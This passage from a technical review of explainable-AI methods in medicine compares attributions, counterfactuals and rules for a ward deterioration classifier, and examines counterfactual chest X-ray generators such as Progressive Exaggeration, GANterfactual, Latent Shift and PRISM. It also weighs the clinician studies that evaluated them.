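| Changes in feature ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.31 (P = .005) | 0.24 (P = .030) |

These leads are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. A difference of 0.17 is equivalent to about one answer in six moving up by one step. For all three types, the average rating fell between neutral and "I agree somewhat".

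The survey's design may partly explain the attribution's lead in ranking changes. Participants had to name five features, and the attribution always showed at least the five with the largest scores, along with their importance. A clinician who wanted to adopt the model's top five could copy them from the attribution. The counterfactuals showed 3.8 features on average and did not rank them by importance.

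After the five cases, a closing questionnaire asked about each type of explanation in general. Attributions still had the highest average for trust (0.74, against 0.46 for counterfactuals and 0.41 for rules), but the adjusted leads were no longer statistically significant (P = .059 for both). The adjusted lead in trust was larger than before, at 0.24, but the estimate was less certain because each participant now rated each type once instead of five times. Differences in understanding of the model or of the explanation were not significant either. Only self-reported influence on which features mattered still showed a significant difference, with attributions ahead of counterfactuals by 0.32 (P = .034) and of rules by 0.35 (P = .021).

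Participants were more critical of counterfactuals in their written comments. Of 23 comments about them, 15 were negative, four positive and four mixed, whereas 15 of the 24 comments about attributions were positive. Even so, 18 of the 39 participants wanted several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, as many as included attributions. Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main explanation, with counterfactuals or rules as a supplement. That seems a fair reading of the preferences, though most participants did not ask for a combination.

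Physicians rated explanations in general as more important after the survey (1.89) than before it (1.50), while nurses' average rating stayed at 1.0. The researchers suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often and so have less use for explanations.

An earlier study suggests the same, though on much more limited evidence. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, asked six Dutch paediatricians about a fictitious seven-year-old girl with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In a first session, the paediatricians rated how important 20 kinds of information would be if a computer suggested a diagnosis. Nearly all gave the highest rating to the evidence for and against the diagnosis. Only a few items had a median rating of "somewhat important" or lower, and one of these was what the likely diagnosis would have been if one feature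 had been different.

In a second session, the same six doctors judged mock-up screens. All agreed that the screen showing supporting and contradicting evidence, which resembled an attribution, helped them understand the system. One did not understand the screen for trying out counterfactuals. The mock-ups had no working model behind them, and the researchers ran no statistical tests because there were only six participants. Brown and colleagues improved on this by using a real classifier, real explanation methods and a larger group.

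### What the ratings cannot settle

The study tested only one method for each type of explanation, with default settings, so some of the complaints about counterfactuals may be about CoMTE rather than counterfactuals in general, and a different generator might have done better. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making time-series counterfactuals, and people found those from the paper's own variational autoencoder the easiest to interpret. The data were radar recordings of gestures and handwritten letters, so the result may not carry over to hospital records, but it shows that ratings can depend on how a counterfactual is made.

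Apart from the changes in ranking, the outcomes were self-reported, so they may not show whether the explanations would affect clinicians' decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors chose drug doses with and without a computer's recommendation. Their reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations changed their doses.

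Self-reports can also overstate how much counterfactuals help people understand a system. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* reports four experiments in which 731 participants saw a system's decisions about drink-driving or chemical safety. Participants found counterfactuals more helpful than explanations beginning with "because", but counterfactuals gave them no corresponding advantage in predicting the system's decisions. Brown and colleagues did not test whether clinicians could predict the ward classifier's decisions, so it remains unclear whether the clinicians understood it as well as they thought.

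The model predicted a high risk for all five patients, so the survey did not cover explanations of low-risk predictions. It also could not distinguish correct alerts from false ones, because the researchers had altered the records and so had no real outcomes to check the predictions against.

Putting attributions first, as recommended, could be risky when an alert is false. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians choosing antidepressants averaged 0.357 accuracy without a recommendation and 0.262 when given a wrong recommendation with a feature-based explanation, which is close to an attribution. The explanation that changes clinicians' rankings most could therefore do the most harm in these cases. A later section covers therapists' reliance on wrong predictions, measured with counterfactuals.

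### Less oxygen and a lower predicted risk

In the ward example, less delivered oxygen is one of the four changes that bring the patient below the alert threshold. Reading this as treatment advice would be dangerous, because it would mean turning the oxygen down. Brown and colleagues did not ask participants how they would treat the patients, so there is no evidence that anyone read it this way.

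Staff usually give more oxygen when a patient's blood oxygen falls, so patients who receive a lot of it tend to be very ill. A classifier can therefore use the treatment as a sign of illness. In the invented example below, extra oxygen halves every patient's risk of deterioration, and hospital staff give it to most of the severely ill patients but few of the others.

| Patients | Number | Number who deteriorate | Risk |
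|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, extra oxygen | 1,600 | 320 | 20% |
| Severely ill, room air | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Mildly ill, extra oxygen | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Mildly ill, room air | 7,600 | 152 | 2% |

Overall, 324 of the 2,000 patients on extra oxygen deteriorate, or 16%, compared with 312 of the 8,000 on room air, or 4%. A classifier given only whether a patient was on oxygen would accurately predict those two risks. In a counterfactual for a severely ill patient on oxygen, changing the input to room air would lower the predicted risk from 16% to 4%. But if a nurse actually took the oxygen away, the patient's risk would double from 20% to 40%.

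The ward classifier uses 55 features and can estimate severity much better than this. But staff also respond to things that may never enter the record, such as how frightened or grey a patient looks. The oxygen setting can therefore reflect staff judgement even after the classifier has accounted for its other features.

More data would not fix this. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) explains that prediction models in general can be accurate about who is at risk and still be a poor guide to treating an individual. It extends this warning to variable-importance scores, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) quotes statements from published papers that treat attributions as causes. In the ward example, the attribution and the rule also pointed to delivered oxygen, so they could mislead a clinician. The counterfactual is probably riskier, because its dotted line shows a specific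 lower level that looks like a target.

### Causal constraints and warning notes

Even a method that limits which features can change could still suggest less oxygen. *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (2022) adopts a common constraint that allows changes only to features that can change. This would rule out a counterfactual in which the patient is 20 years younger, but oxygen is one of the easiest things to change on a ward.

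Developers could instead prevent CoMTE from changing any treatment feature. CoMTE would then have to reach the threshold by replacing other features, perhaps more of them. The clinician would no longer see that the classifier relies on delivered oxygen, which is useful to know when deciding whether to believe an alert. The explanation would still include a lower heart rate, which a clinician could misread as treatment advice.

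A causal model also specifies what else would change. If turning down the oxygen also lowered the patient's blood oxygen and made them breathe faster, the altered record might well receive a higher risk, and CoMTE's suggestion would fail. But the causal relationships in the model have to be right. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) examine when the effect of changing a model's input can indicate a direct cause. By default it shows only an association, and their conditions reveal limits when relevant features are unobserved, such as a nurse's unrecorded worry about a patient.

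Better wording takes less work, and experimental evidence suggests that it helps. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked members of the public to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. In the first experiment, 93 participants considered nine factors, ranging from an advanced degree to an office plant. One group received no information from an AI system, a second learned that a system had predicted a salary below £30,000, and a third also saw counterfactuals, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

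Participants who saw counterfactuals were more willing than either of the other groups to recommend that Tom act on the factors (P < .001 for both comparisons). But they did not consider the factors significantly better predictors of salary than participants who saw only the prediction did. This suggests that the counterfactuals changed what people thought would cause a higher salary, not just how informative they thought the factors were. The effect was fairly small, and the groups did not differ significantly on education and choice of sector, which participants already considered good ways to raise a salary.

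The second experiment, with 271 participants, repeated the first and gave half of them a note. For those who saw counterfactuals, the note said that the system had learned correlations and that its explanations described these, not the causes of a higher salary. Participants who received this note were less willing to recommend action (P = .01), and their willingness no longer differed significantly from that of people who had seen only the prediction.

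Neither experiment involved clinicians or compared counterfactuals with attributions. Nurses and doctors know what oxygen does and would probably reject the suggestion to reduce it, with or without the note. They may be more easily misled when the feature is a laboratory value whose effects they know less well. Tešić and Hahn expect counterfactuals to have at least as strong an effect in unfamiliar subjects. Expertise may not be enough to protect clinicians, since Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) included property professionals and concluded that feature-based explanations can reshape how users understand the world.

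A note on a ward alert would therefore help more if it named the feature, for instance: "This patient's oxygen level is a sign of how ill they are. Reducing it would not make them safer." Tešić and Hahn's participants read their note at the start of a survey and again before the questions, and the whole survey took less than ten minutes. Ward staff would see the note with every alert for months, and many would probably stop reading it.

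## Chest X-rays made to look more or less diseased

With CoMTE, ward staff could see which four measurements had been replaced. An X-ray has no list of measurements, so a counterfactual has to show the change in the image, such as a wider heart or a pool of fluid at the base of a lung. *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2022) does this with Progressive Exaggeration, a method that generates a series of X-rays of the same chest in which a predicted finding gradually grows or fades. The paper first appeared as a preprint in 2021, and DeGrave and colleagues later adapted the method to skin images.

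The classifier takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a probability for each of 14 findings. Singla and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 X-rays from 51,000 patients and chose three findings to explain: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and oedema (fluid in the lungs). On new patients, it scored an X-ray with the finding above one without it 87% of the time for cardiomegaly, 95% for effusion and 91% for oedema.

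### A dial for the prediction

The generator is a GAN with an encoder:

x_c = G(E(x), c)

Here x is the patient's X-ray, E is the encoder and G builds the new image, x_c. The setting c is the probability that the classifier should assign to the new image, so raising c from 0 to 1 produces the series. The researchers divided this range into ten steps and trained a separate generator for each finding, using three losses.

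The adversarial loss is the usual GAN loss, except that the network judging the images also checks whether each one matches the dial setting.

The classifier loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's output for the new image and c. With the dial at 0.9, the loss is 1.36 if the classifier returns 0.2 and 0.04 if it returns 0.8. If the classifier returns 0.99, the loss rises to 0.07, so overshooting brings no benefit here, unlike in CF-VAE. The dial depends on the classifier's probabilities being well calibrated. They are poorly calibrated if, for example, far fewer than 80% of the images scored at 0.8 show the disease. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) warn in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* that counterfactuals are more likely to include irrelevant changes when the classifier is poorly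 calibrated.

The reconstruction loss keeps the images recognisable as the same patient. The generator should return the original X-ray when the dial is set to that X-ray's current probability, and also when the dial is moved and then moved back. A separate network outlines the heart and lungs, and the loss averages the pixel errors within each region so that errors in a small region still count. An object detector checks whether pacemakers and other hardware are as visible in the reconstruction as in the original.

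The researchers removed the losses one at a time to show what each contributes. These are the results for cardiomegaly. The middle column measures how far the generated images differ from real X-rays with a negative prediction, and lower is better.

| Training | Predictions flipped | Distance from real X-rays | Pacemakers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 91% | 166 | 52% |
| No adversarial loss | 89% | 200 | 20% |
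| No classifier loss | 43% | 174 | 55% |
| No reconstruction loss | 92% | 160 | 19% |

Even with all three losses, almost half the pacemakers disappeared. The detector is only about 80% accurate, so the true figure is uncertain. Pacemakers may disappear partly because the reconstruction loss applies only to images that should match the original. It can't apply directly to the counterfactual, because the heart has to be able to appear larger there.

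When a pacemaker disappears from a cardiomegaly counterfactual, a radiologist could think that the classifier had relied on it. Singla and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied on pacemakers by painting over them in X-rays from 300 patients with predicted cardiomegaly. The predicted probability changed by only 0.03 on average, so the disappearance is probably a generator error.

### Realistic images that leave the prediction unchanged

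The main comparison was with CycleGAN, which consists of two GANs. One turns X-rays from the first group into X-rays from the second, and the other does the reverse. An image that passes through both should come back unchanged. This requirement removes the need for paired images, which hospitals rarely have because a patient can't be X-rayed with and without a disease at the same moment.

CycleGAN doesn't need a classifier either. *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) uses it to turn abnormal images, including ones showing tuberculosis, into normal ones and maps the differences. These differences show how the disease changes an image, rather than what would change a model's prediction.

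Singla and colleagues followed earlier work such as *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (2020), but used their classifier's predictions to sort the training images. For each finding, they trained CycleGAN on 2,000 X-rays that the classifier scored above 0.9 and 2,000 that it scored below 0.1. The classifier did not score CycleGAN's output during training.

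CycleGAN's images were the most realistic, but they flipped the prediction only 43% to 57% of the time, depending on the finding, compared with 91% to 98% for Progressive Exaggeration. A change counted as a flip only if the probability moved by more than 0.8. A third method, xGEM, comes from the team behind REVISE and works much like REVISE. It flipped predictions about as often as Progressive Exaggeration for cardiomegaly and effusion but only 66% of the time for oedema, and its images were the least realistic.

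### Heart width and the corners of the lungs

The researchers also measured whether the altered X-rays showed signs that doctors use. For cardiomegaly, they divided the width of the heart by the width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart. For effusion, they looked at the costophrenic recess, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall. Fluid blunts this corner. A detector that was not used to train the generator scored how healthy the corner looked.

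| Average | Real, predicted negative | Altered to positive | Real, predicted positive | Altered to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart width ÷ chest width | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Score for a healthy recess | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

All four changes went in the expected direction and were statistically significant (P < .0001). Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on clinically relevant features. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the generator may change several things at once. When it altered X-rays to show cardiomegaly, the average cardiothoracic ratio reached only the borderline of 0.50, well below the 0.56 in real positives, yet the classifier gave these images probabilities above 0.8. Something other than heart width may have contributed. Widening only the heart would be a more direct test.

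Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. Their alternative has no generator. For a scan that the classifier calls healthy, it works as follows:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Look up a minimal set of pixels in that scan that is enough for a "diseased" prediction when a mask covers the rest.
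3. Shift the pixel values in a small patch of the healthy scan towards the values in that set, a step at a time, until the prediction flips. If it doesn't flip, try a larger patch.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scan images and 277 skin images and report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those made by generative methods. The altered patch does not have to look like a disease, which they accept because they aim to audit the classifier.

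### Twelve radiology residents

Singla and colleagues then asked 12 radiology residents, all at least a year into their training, to assess six X-rays for cardiomegaly. The classifier had rated two positive, two borderline and two negative. For each X-ray, the residents gave their own diagnosis, saw the classifier's decision and said whether they agreed with it. They rated how well they understood the decision, first with no explanation and then with each of three explanations in random order: a saliency map, a video alternating between two CycleGAN images, and a video of the Progressive Exaggeration series. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

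| Statement | No explanation | Saliency map | CycleGAN | Progressive Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the system made this assessment | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| The changes are related to cardiomegaly | – | – | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| The images look like a chest X-ray | – | – | 4.55 | 4.24 |
| The images look like the same patient | – | – | 4.51 | 4.14 |

Progressive Exaggeration scored significantly higher on understanding than no explanation (P = .018), but not significantly higher than the saliency map or CycleGAN. The analysis treated 72 answers from 12 people as independent, so the P value is only approximate. The video formats also differed, with Progressive Exaggeration showing a gradual change and CycleGAN jumping between two images.

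The last three rows show that an image can be realistic without being useful. CycleGAN's images looked more like real X-rays of the same patient, partly because some were nearly identical to the original and therefore explained nothing.

Residents also picked the explanation they found most helpful for each X-ray. Progressive Exaggeration came first, but the size of its lead is unclear because the 57% of responses reported in the paper's text doesn't match the average of 0.24 in the results table.

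The written comments are more informative. Residents complained that the saliency map highlighted parts of the heart but not its border, which they need to judge its size. In 33 comments, they said Progressive Exaggeration helped them understand the decision. But in 23 comments about the condition with no explanation, residents also claimed to understand the classifier, either because they agreed with it or because they assumed it measured the heart as they would. Their ratings of understanding therefore partly reflect agreement.

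Residents also noticed changes in density or contrast unrelated to cardiomegaly, in 17 comments about each type of video. Singla and colleagues suspect that the classifier uses these as a shortcut. This is plausible because hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, which changes how the image looks and makes the heart appear larger. But a generator trained on the same X-rays could have learned to associate these changes with cardiomegaly even if the classifier does not use them. Changing only the contrast of real X-rays and running the classifier again would help show whether it relies on contrast.

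### Adding the classifier to CycleGAN

*GANterfactual* (2022) fixes CycleGAN's main weakness by adding the classifier's output to its training loss. The classifier, which separates X-rays showing pneumonia from healthy ones, was right 91.7% of the time. The researchers chose not to improve it because they also wanted to explain its mistakes.

An ordinary CycleGAN trained on the two groups learns how their images differ. The classifier may use only some of those differences, or may be wrong about which group an image belongs to. When *GANterfactual* turns a healthy X-ray into one with pneumonia, the added loss is

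(p_healthy − 0)² + (p_pneumonia − 1)²

where the two p's are the classifier's probabilities for the new image. If the classifier still considers the image 70% likely to be healthy, the loss is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. At 10% it is 0.02. The other losses are those of CycleGAN, including one that discourages changes to images already in the target group.

With the added loss, 94.7% of the altered images flipped the prediction, compared with 37.8% for the ordinary CycleGAN. Adding pneumonia to images of healthy lungs worked 99.8% of the time, while removing it worked 87.2% of the time.

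The loss pushes the classifier towards complete certainty, so the changes to the images are strong. The researchers chose this for people who don't know what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. They warn that experts might find the images exaggerated, and suggest aiming just past the decision boundary instead, which they had not tested thoroughly.

### Laypeople predict the classifier's output

The *GANterfactual* study analysed results from 118 people recruited online, of whom only eight reported any experience in health care. Each saw one type of explanation, either counterfactuals, LIME or LRP. LIME highlights the segments of an image that mattered most to the prediction, and LRP traces the prediction back through the network to individual pixels.

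After a tutorial and a quiz, participants viewed 12 X-rays, using a slider to blend each one into its counterfactual or heatmap. For each X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis and predicted the classifier's output, then saw the actual output before moving on. At the end, they described in their own words what they thought the classifier based its output on.

People who saw counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers more accurately than people who saw either heatmap, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They also described its reasoning better and were more satisfied with the explanation, by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with LRP and 0.6 compared with LIME. They trusted the system significantly more than people who saw LRP heatmaps did (P = .03), but the difference from LIME was not significant (P = .07).

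The prediction result is weaker evidence that participants understood the classifier than it seems, because the counterfactual reveals the classifier's prediction. The counterfactual is always generated toward the opposite class, so if moving the slider makes the lungs cloudier, the classifier must have labeled the original healthy. Participants could learn this from the feedback without understanding which features the classifier uses. The researchers could have ruled this out by asking for predictions about new X-rays with no explanation on the screen.

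The written descriptions avoid that problem, but their scoring may have missed correct answers. Participants earned points for mentioning cloudiness in the lungs because the labels in the training data recorded it. Some of those who saw heatmaps mentioned the abdomen, spine or heart and got no credit, although they were right if the classifier used those areas.

### From laypeople to clinicians

The finding that CycleGAN needs a classifier loss doesn't depend on who took part, and Singla and colleagues' results support it. The advantage over heatmaps is much less likely to carry over to radiologists, because they can see that a highlighted patch of lung is cloudy, while a layperson doesn't know what to look for there. The residents' ratings fit this. Progressive Exaggeration did not significantly beat the saliency map, although 12 people are too few to rule out a real difference. The pneumonia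 classifier also had a simpler task than a radiologist does, because the researchers had left out X-rays that were abnormal for other reasons.

Medical training doesn't guarantee that someone can read an altered X-ray. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 42 medical students and doctors a real X-ray and two altered versions of it, and asked which version showed a particular condition, such as pneumonia. The participants scored 67% on a sliding scale where an undecided answer earned 50%. The X-rays were altered to change the disease shown rather than a classifier's output, but a doctor who can't recognise the change in an altered X-ray won't learn much from it about a classifier.

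The trust result is the hardest to generalize. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. It is also doubtful that the extra trust in the *GANterfactual* study was a good thing, because the researchers chose the 12 X-rays so that the classifier was wrong about six of them, and participants never learned which six.

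The study didn't test whether counterfactuals help people notice a wrong prediction, although the classifier made enough errors to make this possible. It scored participants on whether they could predict the classifier's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Participants also gave their own diagnoses, but the paper doesn't report whether the explanations made those diagnoses more accurate.

Singla and colleagues came close to such a test too. They asked residents, who could judge the X-rays themselves, whether they agreed with the classifier, but only before showing them any explanation. Asking again afterwards would have shown whether a counterfactual led them to reject a wrong prediction or to accept it.

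## Removing a finding from a chest X-ray step by step

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, showed two radiologists correct and incorrect predictions and asked how confident they were in each. The radiologists saw every prediction once with heatmaps and once with a counterfactual, a short video in which the predicted finding fades from the patient's X-ray.

Latent Shift is meant for other teams to add to a classifier they already have. It uses a plain autoencoder, an encoder and decoder that learn only to reproduce X-rays, so the same autoencoder can serve many classifiers. Progressive Exaggeration needs a GAN trained with the classifier's output, and GANs are slow and difficult to train.

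### One gradient, many frames

The encoder E turns the X-ray x into a latent code z = E(x). The altered code and the altered image are

z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x′_λ = D(z_λ)

Here D is the decoder and f is the classifier's output for one finding. The gradient ∂f(D(z))/∂z gives the rate at which that output rises as each latent number increases. A negative λ therefore moves the code in the direction that lowers the prediction. The video takes four steps:

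1. Encode the X-ray, decode it again and run the classifier on the result.
2. Compute the gradient once.
3. Set λ to −10, then −20 and so on, decoding and classifying an image each time.
4. Stop when the prediction has fallen far enough or starts to rise again, and play the images in order.

REVISE, described earlier, computes a new gradient after every step. Latent Shift instead follows a single straight line through the latent space. This is quicker, but the prediction may stop falling after some distance along the line.

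The target was a 30% fall in the prediction. A prediction of 0.9 would end at about 0.6, which still counts as positive, so the last frame is not always a strict counterfactual. The researchers also tried raising the prediction, but concluded that the finding was clearest when the video removed it.

### The same gradient on raw pixels

Changing the pixels directly, without the autoencoder, usually produces an adversarial image, although it would be simpler. We can see why with a hypothetical classifier that takes an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get the log-odds of a finding. For one patient's X-ray, the log-odds are 1, which is a probability of 0.73.

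The gradient is the list of weights, so it shows which way to move every pixel. Moving one pixel by 1/255, a single shade of grey in an ordinary digital image, changes the log-odds by only 0.00004. But moving all 50,176 pixels this way lowers the log-odds by 1.97, to −0.97. The probability falls to 0.27, which flips the prediction, although no radiologist could see the difference between the two images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes such changes as often barely visible and similar to random noise.

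With an autoencoder, the gradient applies to latent numbers, each of which changes many pixels together. Suppose one latent number brightens a patch of 2,500 pixels evenly. If the classifier's weights for those pixels are a random mix of positive and negative, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.5 in either direction. If the weights are all positive, they add up to 25. The gradient is then 50 times as large, so Latent Shift changes the patch far more. The method therefore favours visible patterns to which the classifier responds consistently. The poster for *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* describes this as the opposite of an adversarial attack.

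How well this works depends on how much the autoencoder compresses the image. With a large latent code, the researchers saw spotty changes that did not clearly alter the heart. A smaller code changed the heart's size, but if the code was too small, the ribs disappeared. They chose a code of 4,608 numbers, largely by how the images looked. Larger codes gave heatmaps that overlapped better with the areas experts had marked, although the videos looked worse.

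The compression also discards details that the classifier uses. Simply encoding and decoding X-rays lowered the average prediction by 0.12 when the finding was present and by 0.04 when it was not. For one classifier, the average prediction for X-rays with pleural effusion fell from 0.54 to 0.32. The details behind the higher predictions were already missing from the first frame, so the video could not show them.

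Cohen and colleagues found better evidence that the explanation depends on the classifier. They randomised the weights in its layers, one layer after another, and checked how quickly each explanation changed. Heatmaps made from the Latent Shift frames changed fastest. Those from Guided Backprop, an attribution method, stayed much the same even with a large part of the classifier randomised.

### Two radiologists, 240 predictions

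The radiologists, who had two and 12 years of experience, assessed 240 X-rays, 40 for each of six findings. The classifier was wrong on half of them, and all its errors were false positives: it predicted a finding that was absent according to the label. For each prediction, the radiologists saw three attribution heatmaps on one occasion and the Latent Shift video with its own heatmap on another. They rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

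*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short paper about this experiment, also gives separate results for masses and for atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung). The table shows how much higher or lower confidence was with Latent Shift than with the attributions.

| Finding | Correct predictions | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| All six findings | +0.15 | +0.04 |
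| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis | +0.23 | −0.03 |

The overall increase for correct predictions was statistically significant (P = .01) but very small, equivalent to about one rating in seven rising by one point. The standard deviation of the changes was 0.95, more than six times the average change, so individual ratings often moved by a point or more in either direction.

The radiologists' confidence in false positives rose by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 1.06, which is indistinguishable from no change (P = .57). A useful explanation would have lowered it, so Latent Shift did not help them reject wrong predictions overall. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings and considered the result a sign of possible overconfidence, though they note that some of the labels may have been wrong.

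Even the small gain is uncertain, because the ratings came from only two people, who could see which method they were using. One of them, E.Z., has the same initials as a co-author of the paper. The study also had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether either format was better than the prediction alone.

### A port and a chest tube

Masses were the most encouraging case, since confidence rose for correct predictions and fell for false ones. The 2023 paper's explanation is that the classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake clear. This is how a counterfactual should help, but the result rests on 40 ratings each of correct and false predictions. The paper also singled out masses and atelectasis because they had the best results of the six findings,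 so chance may explain part of the improvement.

Pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse, was the least convincing. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube that drains the air. One radiologist was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax just because a tube was visible. They counted a resolved pneumothorax as absent, so a recovering patient with a tube still in place could easily be a false positive. As with delivered oxygen on the ward, the model may be using a treatment as a sign of the illness.

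The heatmaps fit this suspicion. The classifier scored an X-ray with pneumothorax above one without it 78% of the time, yet the area each method highlighted barely overlapped with the area experts had outlined, averaging between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). But Cohen and colleagues point out that the images may also have been too coarse to show the small signs at the edge of the lung. Painting over the tubes and running the classifier again would help show whether it relies on them, as it did for pacemakers in the cardiomegaly study.

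*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) describes another check, which runs a Latent Shift counterfactual made for one classifier through a second classifier. If removing the signs of pneumothorax also lowered the output of a classifier for chest tubes, the two classifiers would probably share some features. But the autoencoder might instead have altered the lung and the tube together, even if the pneumothorax classifier used only the lung.

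### Does one black box explain another?

Kelly and colleagues' central objection to generators is that a reader can't easily tell whether a change in the image comes from the classifier, the generator or the search that connects them. This problem occurs in practice, since the autoencoder lowered the effusion predictions before Latent Shift had changed anything on purpose.

Their own method, outlined in the previous section, borrows pixel values from a similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased. A program called ReX chooses those pixels. It divides the scan into four parts and runs the classifier with different combinations of parts left visible and the rest blanked out. It then subdivides the parts in combinations that still give a "diseased" prediction, and repeats the whole process from many random starting divisions. Pixels that often appear in these combinations rank highest,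 and ReX adds pixels in ranked order until the selected ones produce the prediction on their own. A stricter version also requires the prediction to change when these pixels are removed from the full scan.

The method alters a small rectangle on the healthy scan, either where the abnormality was in the other scan or where a clinician chooses. An optional step smooths the rectangle's edges.

The method's images are less realistic because it transfers shades of grey or colour but not their arrangement. The rectangle can take on the brightness of a tumour without its shape or texture. This can be useful in an audit. If a patch that looks nothing like a tumour is enough for a "tumour" prediction, the auditor has found a weakness that a more realistic image might have hidden.

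Kelly and colleagues counted a counterfactual as successful if it flipped the prediction and stayed within a set distance of the original. They measured distance with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people. The stricter version succeeded for 85% of brain scans at a distance of 0.25 and 67% of skin images at a distance of 0.48. *GANterfactual* also flipped most of the brain predictions, but it changed the scans much more, and its altered images looked very similar to one another. They take this as evidence that the GAN had learned a shortcut that it applied to every scan. A diffusion method also made larger changes, and some of its images showed a completely different skin lesion.

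The comparison favours Kelly and colleagues' method, which searches for small changes, while the GAN and the diffusion model ran with their default settings. When larger changes were allowed, the GAN and the diffusion model each flipped more of the skin predictions than Kelly and colleagues' method did. The pixels ReX selects may depend on how the classifier reacts to blank areas, because a partly blanked scan looks unlike anything in ordinary training data.

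The study did not include chest X-rays, and clinicians have not yet assessed the images. A radiologist might learn little from a grey rectangle, even if it closely reflects the classifier. The objection is a good reason to check generated images against simple edits, but it doesn't show that simple edits would explain a prediction better to a doctor.

### Typing the change

Text-guided editors make realistic X-rays without using the diagnostic classifier at all. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator controlled by text, to a public collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. The collection only had yes-or-no labels, so they turned these into captions such as "chest x-ray of a patient showing pleural effusion, cardiomegaly". PRISM edits an X-ray by adding noise to its latent code, then removing the noise under a new caption, such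 as one for a patient with no findings.

The opening example in *PRISM* shows how this differs from explaining a classifier. The patient has a pleural effusion and a medical device. A counterfactual guided by a classifier leaves the diseased area unchanged, but the classifier now classifies the patient as healthy because it had associated the disease with the device. PRISM removes the fluid and keeps the device. The classifier-guided image is more useful for explaining that classifier, because it exposes a shortcut that PRISM's image would conceal. However, it is a poor picture of recovery from an effusion, and Kumar and colleagues present it as a failure.

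In *PRISM*, an article on the website of the research institute Mila, Havaei says the aim is to open the black box and see why a patient is classed as sick. He suggests subtracting the edited X-ray from the original to find the areas "the model associated with the disease", but that model is PRISM, not the classifier that made the diagnosis.

PRISM has learned associations of its own. When Kumar and colleagues asked it to remove cardiomegaly, it also removed the patient's pacemaker, although it kept the pacemaker when asked to remove an effusion from the same patient. In another X-ray, removing the medical devices made the patient look more female. A doctor who treated these images as explanations of a diagnostic classifier could wrongly conclude that the classifier used pacemakers or sex.

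Min, You and colleagues tried to prevent such side effects with *InstructX2X* (2025). They trained a diffusion model on pairs of X-rays taken of the same patient at different times, with instructions to add a finding, remove it or change its severity. InstructX2X predicts the noise in the image with and without the instruction. It edits only where the two predictions differ, and only within the area where radiologists had marked the same finding in other patients. A red overlay called a guidance map shows the editable area.

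Restricting the edits helped preserve the patient's other characteristics. A separate classifier predicted patients' self-reported race from the edited images, with performance measured on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 98.8 with the restrictions and 90.4 without them, compared with 99.6 on real X-rays. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min and colleagues, 2026), a longer version that used more training data, reported a smaller difference, with scores of 97.7 with the restrictions and 96.2 without them.

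The same restriction makes InstructX2X unsuitable for finding shortcuts. If a classifier relies on a chest tube outside the permitted area, the edited X-ray will still contain the tube. The guidance map is meant to show where the editor changed the image, but *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) cautions that a plausible map does not by itself prove that the highlighted location controlled the edit.

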